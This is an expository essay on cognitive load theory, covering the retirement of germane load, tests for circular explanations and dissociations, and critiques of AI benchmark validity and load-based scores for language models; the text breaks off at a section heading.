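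Kalyuga thought the match was wrong. In cognitive load theory, a student who can hold all the interacting elements in mind understands the material, and one who can't may have to learn it by rote. Intrinsic load therefore includes much of what Mayer called generative processing. This is a good objection to the match, but Mayer's distinction could still be useful within his own theory. It at least leads to the definite prediction that students who do only essential processing will remember the material but be unable to apply it.

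### One worked example, two descriptions

Self-explanation was among the best-known ways to raise germane load, so it is a reasonable test of whether anyone needs the concept. Suppose a pupil studies a worked solution of 3x = 4, which divides both sides by 3 to get x = 4/3. A second pupil gets the same solution with a prompt to explain why each step is allowed. She has to remember that an equation stays true if she does the same thing to both sides, and that dividing by 3 undoes multiplying by 3.

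In the three-load description, the solution has the same intrinsic load for both pupils, and explaining it adds germane load for the second. In the two-load description, the prompt has given her a more ambitious goal. She now has to understand the rule as well as follow the steps, so the rule and its connection to each step become additional interacting elements. The two descriptions deal with the possible results as follows:

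| What happens | With germane load | With intrinsic load alone |
|---|---|---|
| She explains the steps and learns more | The prompt raised germane load | The prompt added interacting elements, and she had room for them |
| She tries to explain the steps, gets overwhelmed and learns less | The extra load became extraneous | The prompt added more elements than she had room for |
| She ignores the prompt | She invested little germane load | She didn't take on the extra elements, for reasons outside the theory |

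Both accounts easily explain the first result, but the second is hard to explain in terms of germane load. De Jong quotes a 2007 article in which Kalyuga, before he changed his mind, wrote that germane load could "effectively become a form of extraneous load" if it exceeded the limits of working memory. But extraneous load was supposed to come from unnecessary features of the teaching. Here the load counts as extraneous only because the pupil couldn't cope, although the page and the prompt are the same as before.

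The intrinsic account does better because researchers can estimate the added elements before the pupil takes a test. It also predicts that the prompt will add less load for a pupil who already knows the rule well, since the rule is then part of a schema. But Kalyuga admitted that existing estimates of element interactivity were very rough. He also wanted researchers to define intrinsic load by the learning goal rather than only by the material. If they choose the goal after seeing the results, however, they can describe any helpful activity as intrinsic load, which makes the account circular again.

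The example also supports the third premise, since a teacher can't add the prompt without adding elements. *One for all?!* (2016) describes an experiment designed to vary all three loads separately in a letter-learning task. The experimenters varied the task's complexity to change intrinsic load, split participants' attention to change extraneous load, and varied the presence of schemas to change germane load. But schemas reduce element interactivity, so varying them should have changed intrinsic load too, as we would expect from Kalyuga's premise.

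The pupil who ignores the prompt is harder for Kalyuga to explain. Suppose the teacher offers her a reward for concentrating, and she starts taking the prompt seriously. The page, the prompt and her prior knowledge stay the same, but something has increased. Kalyuga would answer that the reward changed how much working memory she gave to the task, while the task demanded as much as before. So the third premise seems right about extra activities but doubtful about effort, unless effort is not a load.

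### A load that could only be good

In 2004 Paas, Renkl and Sweller defined extraneous load as load from mental activities that interfere with building schemas, and germane load as load from relevant activities. Extraneous load would harm learning and germane load would help it. De Jong summed this up as "what is good is good, what is bad is bad".

The definition might have been harmless if researchers had identified the relevant activities in advance. Several of the studies he reviewed did something else:

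- Gerjets and Scheiter (2003) described students who learned to attend either to the structure of problems or to their surface features. The structure group took longer, apparently because they were abstracting general schemas, which is what germane load was meant to be. But they did worse on new problems with the same structure, so Gerjets and Scheiter counted this work as extraneous.
- Stull and Mayer (2007) found that students who drew their own diagrams of a text learned less than students who received finished ones. They concluded that drawing had caused more extraneous load. De Jong thought it might equally have been useful work that was too demanding.
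- DeLeeuw and Mayer (2008) varied intrinsic and extraneous load by changing the lesson. For germane load, they compared students who later scored high on a transfer test with students who scored low.

In all three studies, the researchers relied partly on test results to decide what to call the load. They could not have found high germane load in students who learned badly, because they would have called that load something else.

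Kalyuga worried that this let researchers credit cognitive load theory with any teaching method that worked, whoever invented it. They could say the method must have raised germane load, without having predicted that it would work. Schnotz and Kürschner, who wanted to keep germane load, had also complained that the theory allowed contradictory explanations of the same results.

The fourth premise describes these studies fairly, but researchers can avoid the circularity. Klepsch and colleagues later asked students how hard they had tried to understand, which students can answer before anyone has marked a test.

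### From a load to a use of resources

Sweller's solution in 2010 was to take germane load out of the sum. He wrote that it "does not constitute an independent source of cognitive load". It refers to the working memory resources that a learner has available for intrinsic load. He also extended element interactivity to extraneous load, since a badly arranged diagram makes the reader keep more things in mind together. The two remaining loads therefore have a common unit, at least in principle:

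total load = intrinsic load + extraneous load

Kalyuga explained the new scheme by separating what a task demands from the resources a real learner devotes to it. The total load is the demand on a fully engaged learner. The devoted resources divide into germane resources, which deal with intrinsic load, and extraneous resources, which deal with extraneous load.

Suppose that a pupil can handle six elements at once, the material has four interacting elements, and a clumsy layout adds three more. The total load is seven, so she can't process everything. If the teacher improves the layout so that it adds only one element, the total is five, and she has room for all four elements of the material. If she is distracted and gives the page only half of her working memory, the total load is still five, but her germane resources have gone down.

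The theory's founders, Sweller and colleagues, adopted the new definition in their 2019 restatement. They recalled that in 1998 they had expected germane load to replace any extraneous load that a teacher removed, so that total load stayed the same. Numerous studies had found that total load fell, so they now held that germane load only redistributes working memory resources from extraneous activities to intrinsic ones.

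This is a better kind of reason than tidiness, but it is weaker than it looks because the results rule out only a complete replacement of one load by the other. They are compatible with a partial replacement, in which, for example, a teacher removes three units of extraneous load and the students add one unit of germane load.

Ratings, which supplied most of the evidence on load, are also a problem. Paas's scale asks students how much effort they invested. If a student stops searching a diagram and uses all the freed resources to understand the geometry, she is working as hard as before, so her rating shouldn't fall under the new definition either. It would fall if she kept some of those resources in reserve, or if students asked about effort really report how demanding the task was. The restated theory needs one of these assumptions to fit the results, and the 2019 article doesn't discuss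 them.

The old idea that germane load adds to the total also still appears in places. A few pages after the redefinition, Sweller and colleagues write that with varied examples the total load "increases due to the germane processing". Perhaps they only mean that comparing examples brings in more elements and so raises intrinsic load, but a reader who had skipped the earlier page would reasonably interpret the sentence in the old way.

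Kalyuga's own argument has a related difficulty. When he argued that intrinsic and germane load overlap, he treated intrinsic load as something learners experience while they connect elements, so a pupil who daydreams would have very little of it. In the new scheme, intrinsic load is what the task would demand of someone fully engaged, so it is as high for the daydreamer as for any other pupil with the same knowledge. This second meaning makes the overlap smaller, because a demand is different from the work someone does to meet it. His conclusion still holds, because if germane load is the work, it was a mistake to add it to the demands.

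### What the theory gained and lost

The main benefit of redefining germane load is that researchers no longer have to measure a third load. Sweller and colleagues now treat intrinsic and extraneous load as the only basic categories. Kalyuga also valued the theory's narrower scope. A teaching method that works by motivating students may be excellent, but it no longer counts as evidence for cognitive load theory.

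The redefinition left the theory without a separate account of a learner's willingness to make an effort. For Schnotz and Kürschner, willingness helped limit germane load, along with working memory capacity and the task itself. Kalyuga accepted that engagement is critical in teaching but said that methods for securing it have to come from outside the theory. That leaves out students who skip worked solutions, who were part of the original problem. Under the new definition, a student who skips a solution and one who studies it carefully face the same load if they know the same amount. They differ in the germane resources they use, but the theory can't explain why.

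De Jong had already pointed out that load and effort are different in ordinary English. A system experiences load and exerts effort. The 1998 article had made much the same distinction, between the load a task imposes and the capacity a person allocates to it, but later writers often used the words interchangeably. The redefinition restores the difference but doesn't provide a way to measure effort, which is still needed to learn about germane resources.

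Some researchers have therefore gone back to measuring a third quantity without calling it a load. *When arousal meets cognitive load* (2026) uses the term "germane processing" for the way learners actively invest their resources. It cites evidence that measures of germane processing are only weakly related to how difficult people find a task, but strongly related to how strategically they engage with it. If that holds up, it is a reason to keep asking about engagement and to keep the answers separate from the load scores.

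Work that applies the theory still commonly uses the three types. *Translating the learning sciences into practice*, a 2021 primer for people who teach clinicians, advises instructors to minimise extraneous load and maximise germane load. Hefter and colleagues (2023) describe germane load much as the theory's founders did in 1998, as the actual work of learning, which may have too few resources if the other loads use too many. By contrast, *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* recognises only two sources of load.

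The choice of definition may not make much difference to a teacher. *Exploring the Effect of Augmented Reality on Cognitive Load, Attitude, Spatial Ability* (2022) lists three types of load but notes that both versions of the theory support the same guidelines for designing lessons. That is true of the advice to remove clutter. The advice to "maximise germane load" is less useful, because under the old definition a teacher can tell whether she has followed it only by checking whether her students learned.

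### A test for circular explanations

Sports commentators often say that a team won because it wanted the win more, usually with no evidence except that it won. If the other team had scored in the last minute, they would have said the same about that team. The explanation may be true, since some teams probably do try harder than others, but no result could count against it.

Germane load had the same fault. An explanation is circular when it uses a quantity to explain an outcome but the quantity can be identified only by that outcome. A simple test is whether the quantity could be found high when the outcome is bad. For the commentators, this would mean finding a losing team that had wanted the win more. They would need some other sign of wanting it, such as how far the players ran, and they would have to choose it before the match.

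Element interactivity passes the test because a researcher can count five interacting elements whether the student learns everything or nothing. Germane load, as researchers used it in the studies above, fails. The redefined version can pass, because a pupil might devote all of her working memory to material with too many interacting elements and still learn very little. But if a researcher estimates her germane resources from her exam mark, the reasoning is circular again. The test therefore has to apply to how researchers measure a quantity as well as how they define it.

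Some measures, such as the 2013 questionnaire by Leppink and colleagues, fall in between. Students get a high germane score on it by agreeing that the activity improved their understanding. A student can get a high germane score and then fail the exam, but she is still reporting an outcome, which is how much she thinks she learned. If she does well on the exam instead, it would be odd to say that she learned a lot because she thought she had.

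The test works just as well for measures of a language model's "effort", including the deep-thinking ratio. Such a measure passes if it can be high when the model's answer is wrong. The test is fairly easy to pass. Even the number of letters in a student's surname passes, because it can be high when she learns badly, though it has nothing to do with how hard she is thinking.

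## What shows that two measures track two different things

A measure of effort and a measure of difficulty can both avoid circularity and still track the same thing. Psychologists usually try to rule this out by looking for a dissociation, in which a manipulation changes only one measure or moves the two in opposite directions. For example, a cluttered lesson might slow students' reactions without raising their effort ratings. Whether this shows that reaction times and ratings track different loads depends on the kind of dissociation and on how each measure relates to whatever underlies it.

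### One load and a measure with a floor

In a single dissociation, a manipulation changes one measure and has no detectable effect on another. Suppose there is only one kind of load, which runs from 0 to 10, and students' effort ratings equal it. The students also press a key whenever a light comes on. They respond to every light at loads up to 5, and miss one more for each unit of load above that.

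| Lesson | Hidden load | Effort rating | Lights missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 4 |

An experimenter who compares lessons A and B will find that B raises the effort rating by two points but doesn't change the number of missed lights. She might conclude that B adds a special load that students can feel but doesn't distract them. If she had compared C and D, the same two units of load would have changed both measures. The number of missed lights can't go below zero, so it can't show differences between easy lessons.

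A single dissociation therefore supports only the conclusion that the two measures aren't interchangeable in the range the experimenter tested. Even this conclusion assumes the unchanged measure really didn't change. With 20 students in each group, a small effect can easily go unnoticed.

Psychologists have also relied on manipulations that affect both measures but one more than the other. In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) re-examined results of this kind that researchers had cited as evidence for two types of reasoning, one intuitive and one reflective. In one experiment, Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) asked people to judge whether arguments were logically valid. Under time pressure, their judgments depended more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed, as though they could no longer reason reflectively.

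But people accepted the four kinds of argument in almost the same order with and without time pressure. They accepted believable valid arguments most often, then believable invalid ones, then unbelievable valid ones, and unbelievable invalid ones least often. A single quantity, such as how strong an argument seems, could produce both sets of answers if time pressure changed how people turn that strength into a yes or a no. The standard statistical analysis doesn't allow for this because it assumes a straight-line relation between the hidden quantity and each measure, which is false for any measure with a floor or a ceiling.

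### Double dissociations

In a double dissociation, one manipulation changes only the first measure and another changes only the second. This looks like much stronger evidence that the measures track different things, and neuropsychologists have long used it to argue that the brain does two jobs separately. For example, one patient might read normally but fail to recognise faces, while another recognises faces but can't read.

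Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can also mimic a double dissociation. Something similar happens in a house with gas heating and electric air conditioning, where both are off on a mild day. A cold spell raises only the gas bill, and a heatwave raises only the electricity bill. The two bills show a double dissociation even though only the outdoor temperature has changed. This happens because gas use falls as the temperature rises, electricity use rises with it, and each has a minimum.

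Kadlec and van Rooij note in *Beyond Existence* that if both measures rise with the hidden quantity, a researcher can reject the single-process explanation as soon as two conditions come out in opposite orders on the two measures. The two patients' scores would therefore rule out a single quantity such as overall brain health, if it could only improve reading and face recognition. So a double dissociation can be good evidence for two quantities, but only for someone who already knows whether each measure rises or falls with the hidden quantity.

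### Reversed associations

Dunn and Kirsner proposed a pattern that needs less prior knowledge. In a reversed association, two measures go up together between one pair of conditions and move in opposite directions between another pair. Three lessons are enough to show it:

| Lesson | Difficulty rating | Effort rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |

Suppose that one hidden quantity determines both ratings, and that each rating either never falls or never rises as the quantity grows. The difficulty ratings are 2, 4 and 6 for lessons 1, 2 and 3, so the hidden quantity in lesson 2 must lie between its values in lessons 1 and 3. The effort rating for lesson 2 must then lie between 3 and 4. It is 5, so one quantity can't have produced both sets of ratings in this way.

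The argument doesn't require linear relationships or matching scales, and the researcher needn't know whether effort rises or falls with the hidden quantity. Floors and ceilings don't affect the argument either, because they can shrink the differences between conditions but can't change the order of the conditions.

Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that a reversed association requires independent processes. Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample in which one process has strength p and the other always has strength −p². A score that adds the two, p − p², rises until p is 0.5 and then falls, while a score that depends on p alone keeps rising. The two scores show a reversed association even though the first process completely determines the second. So the pattern can show that there are two processes without showing that they can vary separately. This matters for effort and difficulty because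 people may decide how hard to try largely by judging how hard the task is.

### Measures that rise and then fall

Even a reversed association shows that two measures track different things only if neither measure changes direction as the underlying quantity increases, and this is doubtful for effort. Students may try harder as lessons get harder until a lesson seems hopeless, and then give up. A single quantity, the demands of the lesson, could therefore explain the results for the three lessons above if lesson 3 was so demanding that some students stopped trying.

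*State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) gives an example from research on how people learn to sort pictures into categories. In a well-known model, the learner divides attention between two features of the picture, and w is the share that goes to the first. On a task where only the first feature matters, performance improves as w rises from 0 to 1. On a task where both features matter equally, performance improves until w reaches 0.5 and then gets worse. Performance on the two tasks therefore shows a reversed association, even though only w has changed.

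Ashby and Bamber prefer to plot one measure against the other under many conditions. The points generally fall on a single curve, which may bend, if only one underlying quantity varies, but they can spread over an area if two do. Three lessons are too few to distinguish these cases, because a bent curve can pass through any three points.

Choosing one condition well can help more than adding many. Suppose the experimenter pays some students to persist with lesson 3, and they still rate its difficulty at 6 but now rate their effort at 7. If difficulty ratings rise steadily with the demands of the lesson, the demands haven't changed, so something else must have raised the effort. Students giving up because the lesson is hard therefore can't fully explain the effort ratings.

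Even a convincing result of this kind shows only how many quantities varied in the experiment. Ashby and Bamber note that a single varying quantity is consistent with a model that has one, two or 27 cognitive systems. Conversely, two varying quantities might be aspects of what a psychologist would call a single construct, so a plot can't settle whether effort and difficulty should count as one construct or two.

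### Noise

The argument about the three lessons treated the averages as exact. Suppose that effort ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and that 20 different students rated each lesson. The standard error of the difference between two lessons is 2 × √(2/20), or about 0.63. The drop from 5 to 4 is only 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 100 students per lesson, the same drop would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. An experimenter who compares dozens of conditions will also find some reversals by luck, so the test has to cover all the conditions together.

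Stephens and colleagues used a test that does this. It finds the averages that come closest to the observed ones while putting the conditions in the same order on both measures, then estimates how often noise alone would produce a misfit as large as the one observed. They ran it 16 times on the reasoning experiments. Most of the original papers hadn't reported how much the scores varied, so Stephens and colleagues had to assume a standard deviation. With an optimistic value of 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, six of the 16 tests pointed to more than one quantity. With 0.20 or 0.30, none did.

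This weakens the original claims, but it doesn't prove that people have only one way of reasoning. Noisy data rarely rule out a single quantity, even when there are two. Averaging can cause the opposite mistake. Stephens and colleagues mention a category-learning experiment in which an apparent sign of two quantities came from averaging over subgroups who had learned differently.

### Two constructs, each measured in two ways

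Researchers find dissociations by changing something and seeing which measures respond. Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix instead uses correlations to check both convergent and discriminant validity. It requires measuring at least two constructs ("traits"), each with the same two or more methods.

For effort and difficulty, students could rate both after each problem, and a teacher who had watched them could rate both as well. These correlations are invented:

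| | Effort, student | Difficulty, student | Effort, teacher | Difficulty, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, student | (0.85) | | | |
| Difficulty, student | 0.50 | (0.88) | | |
| Effort, teacher | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| Difficulty, teacher | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.45 | (0.83) |

The numbers in brackets show how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. Students' and teachers' ratings agree fairly well, with correlations of 0.60 for effort and 0.65 for difficulty. This agreement is called convergent validity. Both correlations should be higher than the 0.25 and 0.22 between a student's rating of one construct and a teacher's rating of the other. They should also be higher than the 0.50 and 0.45 between different constructs rated by the same person. Both are higher in each case. The second requirement is usually the hardest to meet, because people who give high ratings tend to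 give them for everything.

Now suppose the students' ratings of effort and difficulty correlated at 0.75, but their effort ratings correlated with their teachers' at only 0.30. A student's effort rating would then predict her own difficulty rating better than it predicted her teacher's rating of her effort. The questionnaire would be measuring something, but there would be little reason to call it effort. The activity wheel had the same problem when it gave rats similar scores for hunger and thirst.

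The matrix can also mislead when two constructs are related. Hard problems usually take more effort, so some of the 0.50 correlation may reflect that relationship rather than how students use rating scales. The best remedy is to include problems on which the constructs should differ. Adding up 200 two-digit numbers is easy but takes effort, and people may abandon an impossible puzzle after a few seconds. Researchers need problems like these for language models too, to distinguish a model that only registers difficulty from one that also deliberates for longer.

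### The strongest evidence for three loads

Two experiments by DeLeeuw and Mayer (2008) are probably the best evidence that intrinsic, extraneous and germane load are separate. DeLeeuw and Mayer used a narrated animation to teach a total of 155 students how an electric motor works. They varied extraneous load by giving some students on-screen text that repeated the narration, and intrinsic load by using both complex and simple sentences within the same lesson.

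The students pressed a key when the background changed colour, rated their mental effort at eight points in the lesson, and rated the lesson's difficulty at the end. Response times were most sensitive to the redundant text, and effort ratings to sentence complexity. Difficulty ratings were most sensitive to whether students later scored high or low on a transfer test, which DeLeeuw and Mayer took as a sign of germane load. The correlations between the three measures were generally low. If all three had measured total load, they should have correlated more strongly.

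Zu, Hutson and colleagues (2018), in *Use of Eye-Tracking Technology to Investigate Cognitive Load Theory*, repeated the design with 51 students from a physics class for future primary school teachers, and analysed 46 of them. The averages came out as follows, with response times in milliseconds and both ratings on scales from 1 to 9:

| Comparison | Response time | Effort rating | Difficulty rating |
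|---|---|---|---|
| With / without redundant text | 1,245 / 968 | 5.45 / 4.41 | 5.39 / 5.22 |
| Complex / simple sentences | 1,113 / 1,101 | 5.17 / 4.70 | not collected |
| High / low transfer score | 1,139 / 1,086 | 4.88 / 4.97 | 4.78 / 5.64 |

Four of these differences were statistically significant. Redundant text slowed responses and raised effort ratings, complex sentences raised effort ratings, and students with low transfer scores found the lesson more difficult. Zu and colleagues concluded that their results matched those of DeLeeuw and Mayer.

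The match is real, but "most sensitive" conceals a problem. The redundant text raised effort ratings by about 0.65 standard deviations and response times by about 0.66, so effort ratings detected extraneous load just as well as response times did. They came out as the measure of intrinsic load because sentence complexity had a more consistent effect on them, although it moved them by only half a point. (Each student rated both kinds of sentence, which makes a small difference easier to detect.)

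Effort ratings and response times therefore show only a single dissociation, since complexity changed effort ratings but not response times. As in the floor example, one load could produce this result if complex sentences added too little load to slow a key press. The averages don't require a second load either, because they fall in the same order on both measures. From lowest to highest effort, they are the lessons without redundant text (with a response time of 968), simple sentences (1,101), complex sentences (1,113) and the lessons with redundant text (1,245). These averages share data, because the same students read both kinds of sentence, so a proper test would use the four combinations of text and complexity separately.

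Difficulty ratings and response times come closer to a double dissociation. Redundant text changed response times but not difficulty ratings, while transfer scores were related to difficulty ratings but not to response times. But transfer was measured, not manipulated. Kalyuga objected that DeLeeuw and Mayer never manipulated germane load, and only assumed it differed because students performed differently afterwards.

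A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve germane load, is that students who followed the lesson found it easier and did better on the test. That would explain why the supposedly high-germane group gave lower difficulty ratings.

With the multitrait-multimethod matrix, Campbell and Fiske asked for high correlations between different measures of the same trait, as well as low correlations between measures of different traits. DeLeeuw and Mayer ended up with one measure for each load, so they could not check whether two measures of the same load agreed. The low correlations they found might mean that the measures track different loads, but key presses and questionnaires might also correlate weakly because they are different methods, or because one of them is unreliable.

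Zu and colleagues published a full replication in the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 2020. FORRT's *A comparison of three measures of cognitive load*, an entry on the 2008 study in an online atlas of replications, records it as successful. The replication makes it less likely that the original pattern was a fluke, but it used the same design, so it can't resolve Kalyuga's objection. Zu's doctoral dissertation, *Using Multiple Ways to Investigate Cognitive Load Theory*, includes the replication and acknowledges that germane load was only "indirectly ascertained". It also reports that the data supported Sweller's 2010 version of the theory, which redefined germane load.

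The 2018 study added eye movements, and again different measures seemed to match different loads. For example, students looked at each point for less time when there was redundant text. But students with the text spent 38% of their time on the animation, compared with 86% for students without it, so the shorter looks may come from reading rather than from extraneous load. Some of the statistics also overstate how certain the results are. The test of where students looked has 366 degrees of freedom (46 students times eight sentences, minus two), so it treats each student's eight sentences as if they came from eight different students.

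A later experiment with 78 participants, *Differentiating Different Types of Cognitive Load*, did try to manipulate germane load. One group mentally animated the material, another received interesting but irrelevant details to raise extraneous load, and a control group received the basic lesson. The mental animation group had a significantly higher load than the other two. The experiment addresses the complaint that nobody had manipulated germane load, but not Kalyuga's other argument, that such tasks also raise intrinsic load.

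### Fifty-six AI benchmarks

The same checks work on tests of AI models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks (sets of test questions with a scoring rule). Seventeen were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety properties such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on them and labelled each benchmark with a concept, based mainly on what its makers said it measured. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the models barely differed and four with formatting problems.

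Desai and colleagues checked how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed well. But reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as strongly as with each other, so they had convergent validity without much discriminant validity. Many safety benchmarks lacked convergent validity, and those labelled bias or refusal often agreed weakly or not at all with others of the same label. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bad design, since "bias" may cover several different things.

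Some benchmarks seem to have the wrong label. In one question from BBQ, a popular test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15.

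The scoring method mattered as much as it had for the rats. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, some compare a free answer with a fixed one, and some have another language model judge the answer. When Desai and colleagues used shared concept and shared scoring method together to predict how well two benchmarks would agree, scoring method had twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). When they only separated benchmarks with an AI judge from all the others, scoring method had a weight of 0.526 and shared concept no longer improved the prediction.

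Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks seemed to track two different things. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, which measures whether a model turns down harmless requests. Desai and colleagues also predicted which individual questions a model would get right, using either one underlying trait for both benchmarks or a separate trait for each. Using separate traits improved the predictions more for this pair than for any other.

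However, the gas and electricity bills would also pass a test like this. Caution alone could make a model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues note that their single-trait model can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions, so they describe reversing the scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Unless they also reversed the over-refusal scores, a single trait of caution would produce the advantage they report for separate traits. The two benchmarks are still worth having, because a developer wants to know about both kinds of mistake. A model that improved on both at once would be better evidence that they measure more than caution.

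The capability results have a different problem, which Desai and colleagues acknowledge. One general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks, whatever they are meant to measure. Among children aged 5 to 15, for example, vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly because both improve with age, even though they are different abilities. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to be better at most things. Tests of reasoning and knowledge could therefore rank the models in almost the same order even if the two abilities are quite different.

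Desai and colleagues suggest that future work could remove the largest component that all the benchmarks share and then correlate what is left. This would help, but reasoning may be a large part of general ability, so it might also remove part of what the benchmarks are supposed to measure. A researcher could instead change something within one model, which keeps its general ability the same. If giving a model an encyclopedia raises its knowledge scores and leaves its reasoning scores alone, that is at least a single dissociation. For stronger evidence, the researcher would need another change that improves reasoning without adding knowledge, and would have to check that neither set of scores was already at its ceiling.

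## Load: scores that carry the load types over to language models

Sweller stopped counting germane load as a separate load in 2010, but several researchers have since proposed formulas for it. They usually start from the three-load version of cognitive load theory and look for a number to represent each load. As recently as July 2026, *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)*, a formal model of beliefs as a graph, defined germane load as the amount of restructuring in an update that keeps the beliefs coherent.

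### A formula for each load

Cognitive Load Traces, which Liu and Yu (2025) introduced in *Cognitive Load Traces as Symbolic and Visual Accounts of Deep Model Cognition*, gives a language model a value for all three loads at every token. Each load is a weighted sum of two proxies:

| Load | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | How widely the model spreads its attention | How far a token's hidden states are from their average |
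| Extraneous | How often a lookup in the cache fails | How unstable the next-token probabilities are |
| Germane | How little successive layers push the hidden state the same way (low "consolidation") | How little strong attention goes to "active" concepts (low "reuse") |

Attention is the part of a layer that lets a token use information from earlier tokens. It gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The cache stores the results of earlier computations so that the software running the model doesn't have to repeat them.

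These proxies aren't very specific to their loads. Attention may spread out because a problem has many interacting elements, which is intrinsic load, or because the prompt is full of irrelevant text, which is extraneous load. Cache failures depend partly on the software, so an engineer might lower the model's measured extraneous load by giving the cache more memory, without changing the prompt or the model.

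Before adding the proxies, Liu and Yu normalise each one over the text. They subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range, which is the distance between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list:

normalised value = (value − median) / interquartile range

Suppose a proxy takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 over five tokens. The median is 3 and the interquartile range is 4 − 2 = 2, so the normalised values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 3. The paper states that each load lies between 0 and 1, but two of these values are negative and one is above 1. No later step in the formulas brings them back into range.

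A second text with the values 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 would produce the same normalised values. This is the more serious problem, because intrinsic load should be higher for a harder task. If a hard problem doubled the spread of attention throughout, the normalisation would remove the difference. The traces can show where in a text a proxy is unusually high, but not which of two texts is harder for the model.

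The formula for germane load is odd for another reason. If c is the normalised consolidation term, r is the normalised reuse term and the γs are weights, then

germane load = γ₁(1 − c) + γ₂(1 − r)

so germane load goes up when consolidation and reuse go down. With both weights at 0.5, a fall in both terms from 0.5 to −0.5 raises it from 0.5 to 1.5. Liu and Yu describe germane load as the effort of building schemas, and perhaps a model has most of that work to do when it can't reuse anything yet. But a model that never managed to connect the pieces would also get a high score. They report that germane load rises during successful planning, without saying how often it rises when planning fails.

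Showing that the three components are separate would require changing them one at a time, for example by cluttering a problem and checking that only extraneous load goes up. The paper reports no such test. Instead it combines the components with learned weights and judges the total by its correlation with errors, which is 0.87. Attention and hidden-state measures alone reached 0.58, and cache and decoding measures alone reached 0.63. The paper doesn't explain what the weights were trained to predict. If it was errors, some of the 0.87 comes from the fitting. Even if it wasn't, a score that predicts errors well doesn't necessarily measure load. Teachers were supposed to encourage germane load, so it is strange to count it towards a total that triggers an intervention when it gets too high.

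Liu and Yu also found that 73% of reasoning errors coincided with an extraneous load above 0.8. In the five-token example, the scale puts one token in five above 0.8 more or less regardless of what the model is doing. A long answer could contain dozens of such tokens, so the 73% is hard to interpret without knowing how many correct steps also coincided with one.

The interventions seem to have worked. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 65.1% to 70.2%. But outsiders could use that model only through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't reveal attention weights or hidden states, and the paper doesn't explain how the loads were computed.

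### Ratings, token counts and puzzles

A simpler way to get a value for intrinsic load is to ask the model. *Cognitive Load-Aware Inference* (Zhang, 2025) has the model break a question into sub-questions, rate its complexity from 1 to 10 and propose a token budget for the answer. The rating is close to Paas's effort scale, and de Jong's objection applies here too, since nobody knows what a rating of 6 means.

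Zhang defines extraneous load as computation that doesn't help answer the question, and germane load as computation that does. The proposed method classifies text as extraneous if it gets little attention from the question and germane if it gets a lot, so the two loads are opposite ends of one measurement. If a researcher instead judges which steps were useful by the final answer, germane load fails the circularity test, as it did in the classroom studies.

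Zhang reports tokens and accuracy but no values for the loads. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B used 310 tokens per problem instead of 485, and its accuracy hardly changed (92.3% against 92.5%). A prompt that simply asked for a shorter answer might have done as well, but Zhang didn't try one. With Llama-3-8B, the count fell from 450 tokens to 290 while the time per problem rose from 1.8 to 3.5 seconds, so the count probably leaves out much of what the model wrote while it planned and checked.

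*Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (Adapala, 2025) addresses the old problem of finding a common unit for the load types by counting tokens. Intrinsic load is the number of relevant tokens in the prompt, extraneous load is the number of irrelevant ones, and performance should drop sharply when their sum exceeds the model's capacity, W. This sum can at least be calculated, but it gives a long list of easy facts more intrinsic load than a short, hard riddle. Sweller used the example of chemical symbols to warn against confusing the amount of material with its intrinsic load in this way.

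Adapala's own results also count against it. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 85% of questions correctly from relevant text alone, and 82% when neutral filler made the prompt as long as the cluttered ones. When unrelated documents made up 80% of the prompt, it answered 72% correctly. If that difference is real (the confidence intervals overlap), some irrelevant tokens can do more harm than the same number of others. Accuracy also fell gradually as the share of clutter grew, from 82% to 78% to 72%, without a sharp drop that might mark W.

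*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) controls the loads instead of measuring them. Its logic puzzles describe several people, change their clothes or music statement by statement, and end with a question such as what colour socks Brent is wearing. More people and attributes mean more intrinsic load, and more statements about people other than Brent mean more extraneous load. The total number of statements stands for germane load, because the model has to keep track for longer. Longer puzzles lowered accuracy in all 22 models tested, and only two models were still above 50% at 250 statements. So the load meant to help learners was the most damaging of the three. Kaiser and colleagues say length is only a proxy for conditions that demand germane load, but teachers would probably not regard added length as germane load.

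Their setting for extraneous load shows how hard it is to change one load alone. Most models did worst when 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant, and better when even fewer were. In a puzzle with 100 statements, going from 50% to 5% relevant statements raises extraneous load by adding 45 distractors, but it also lowers intrinsic load because the model has only 5 changes to follow instead of 50.

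### The same problem in different prompts

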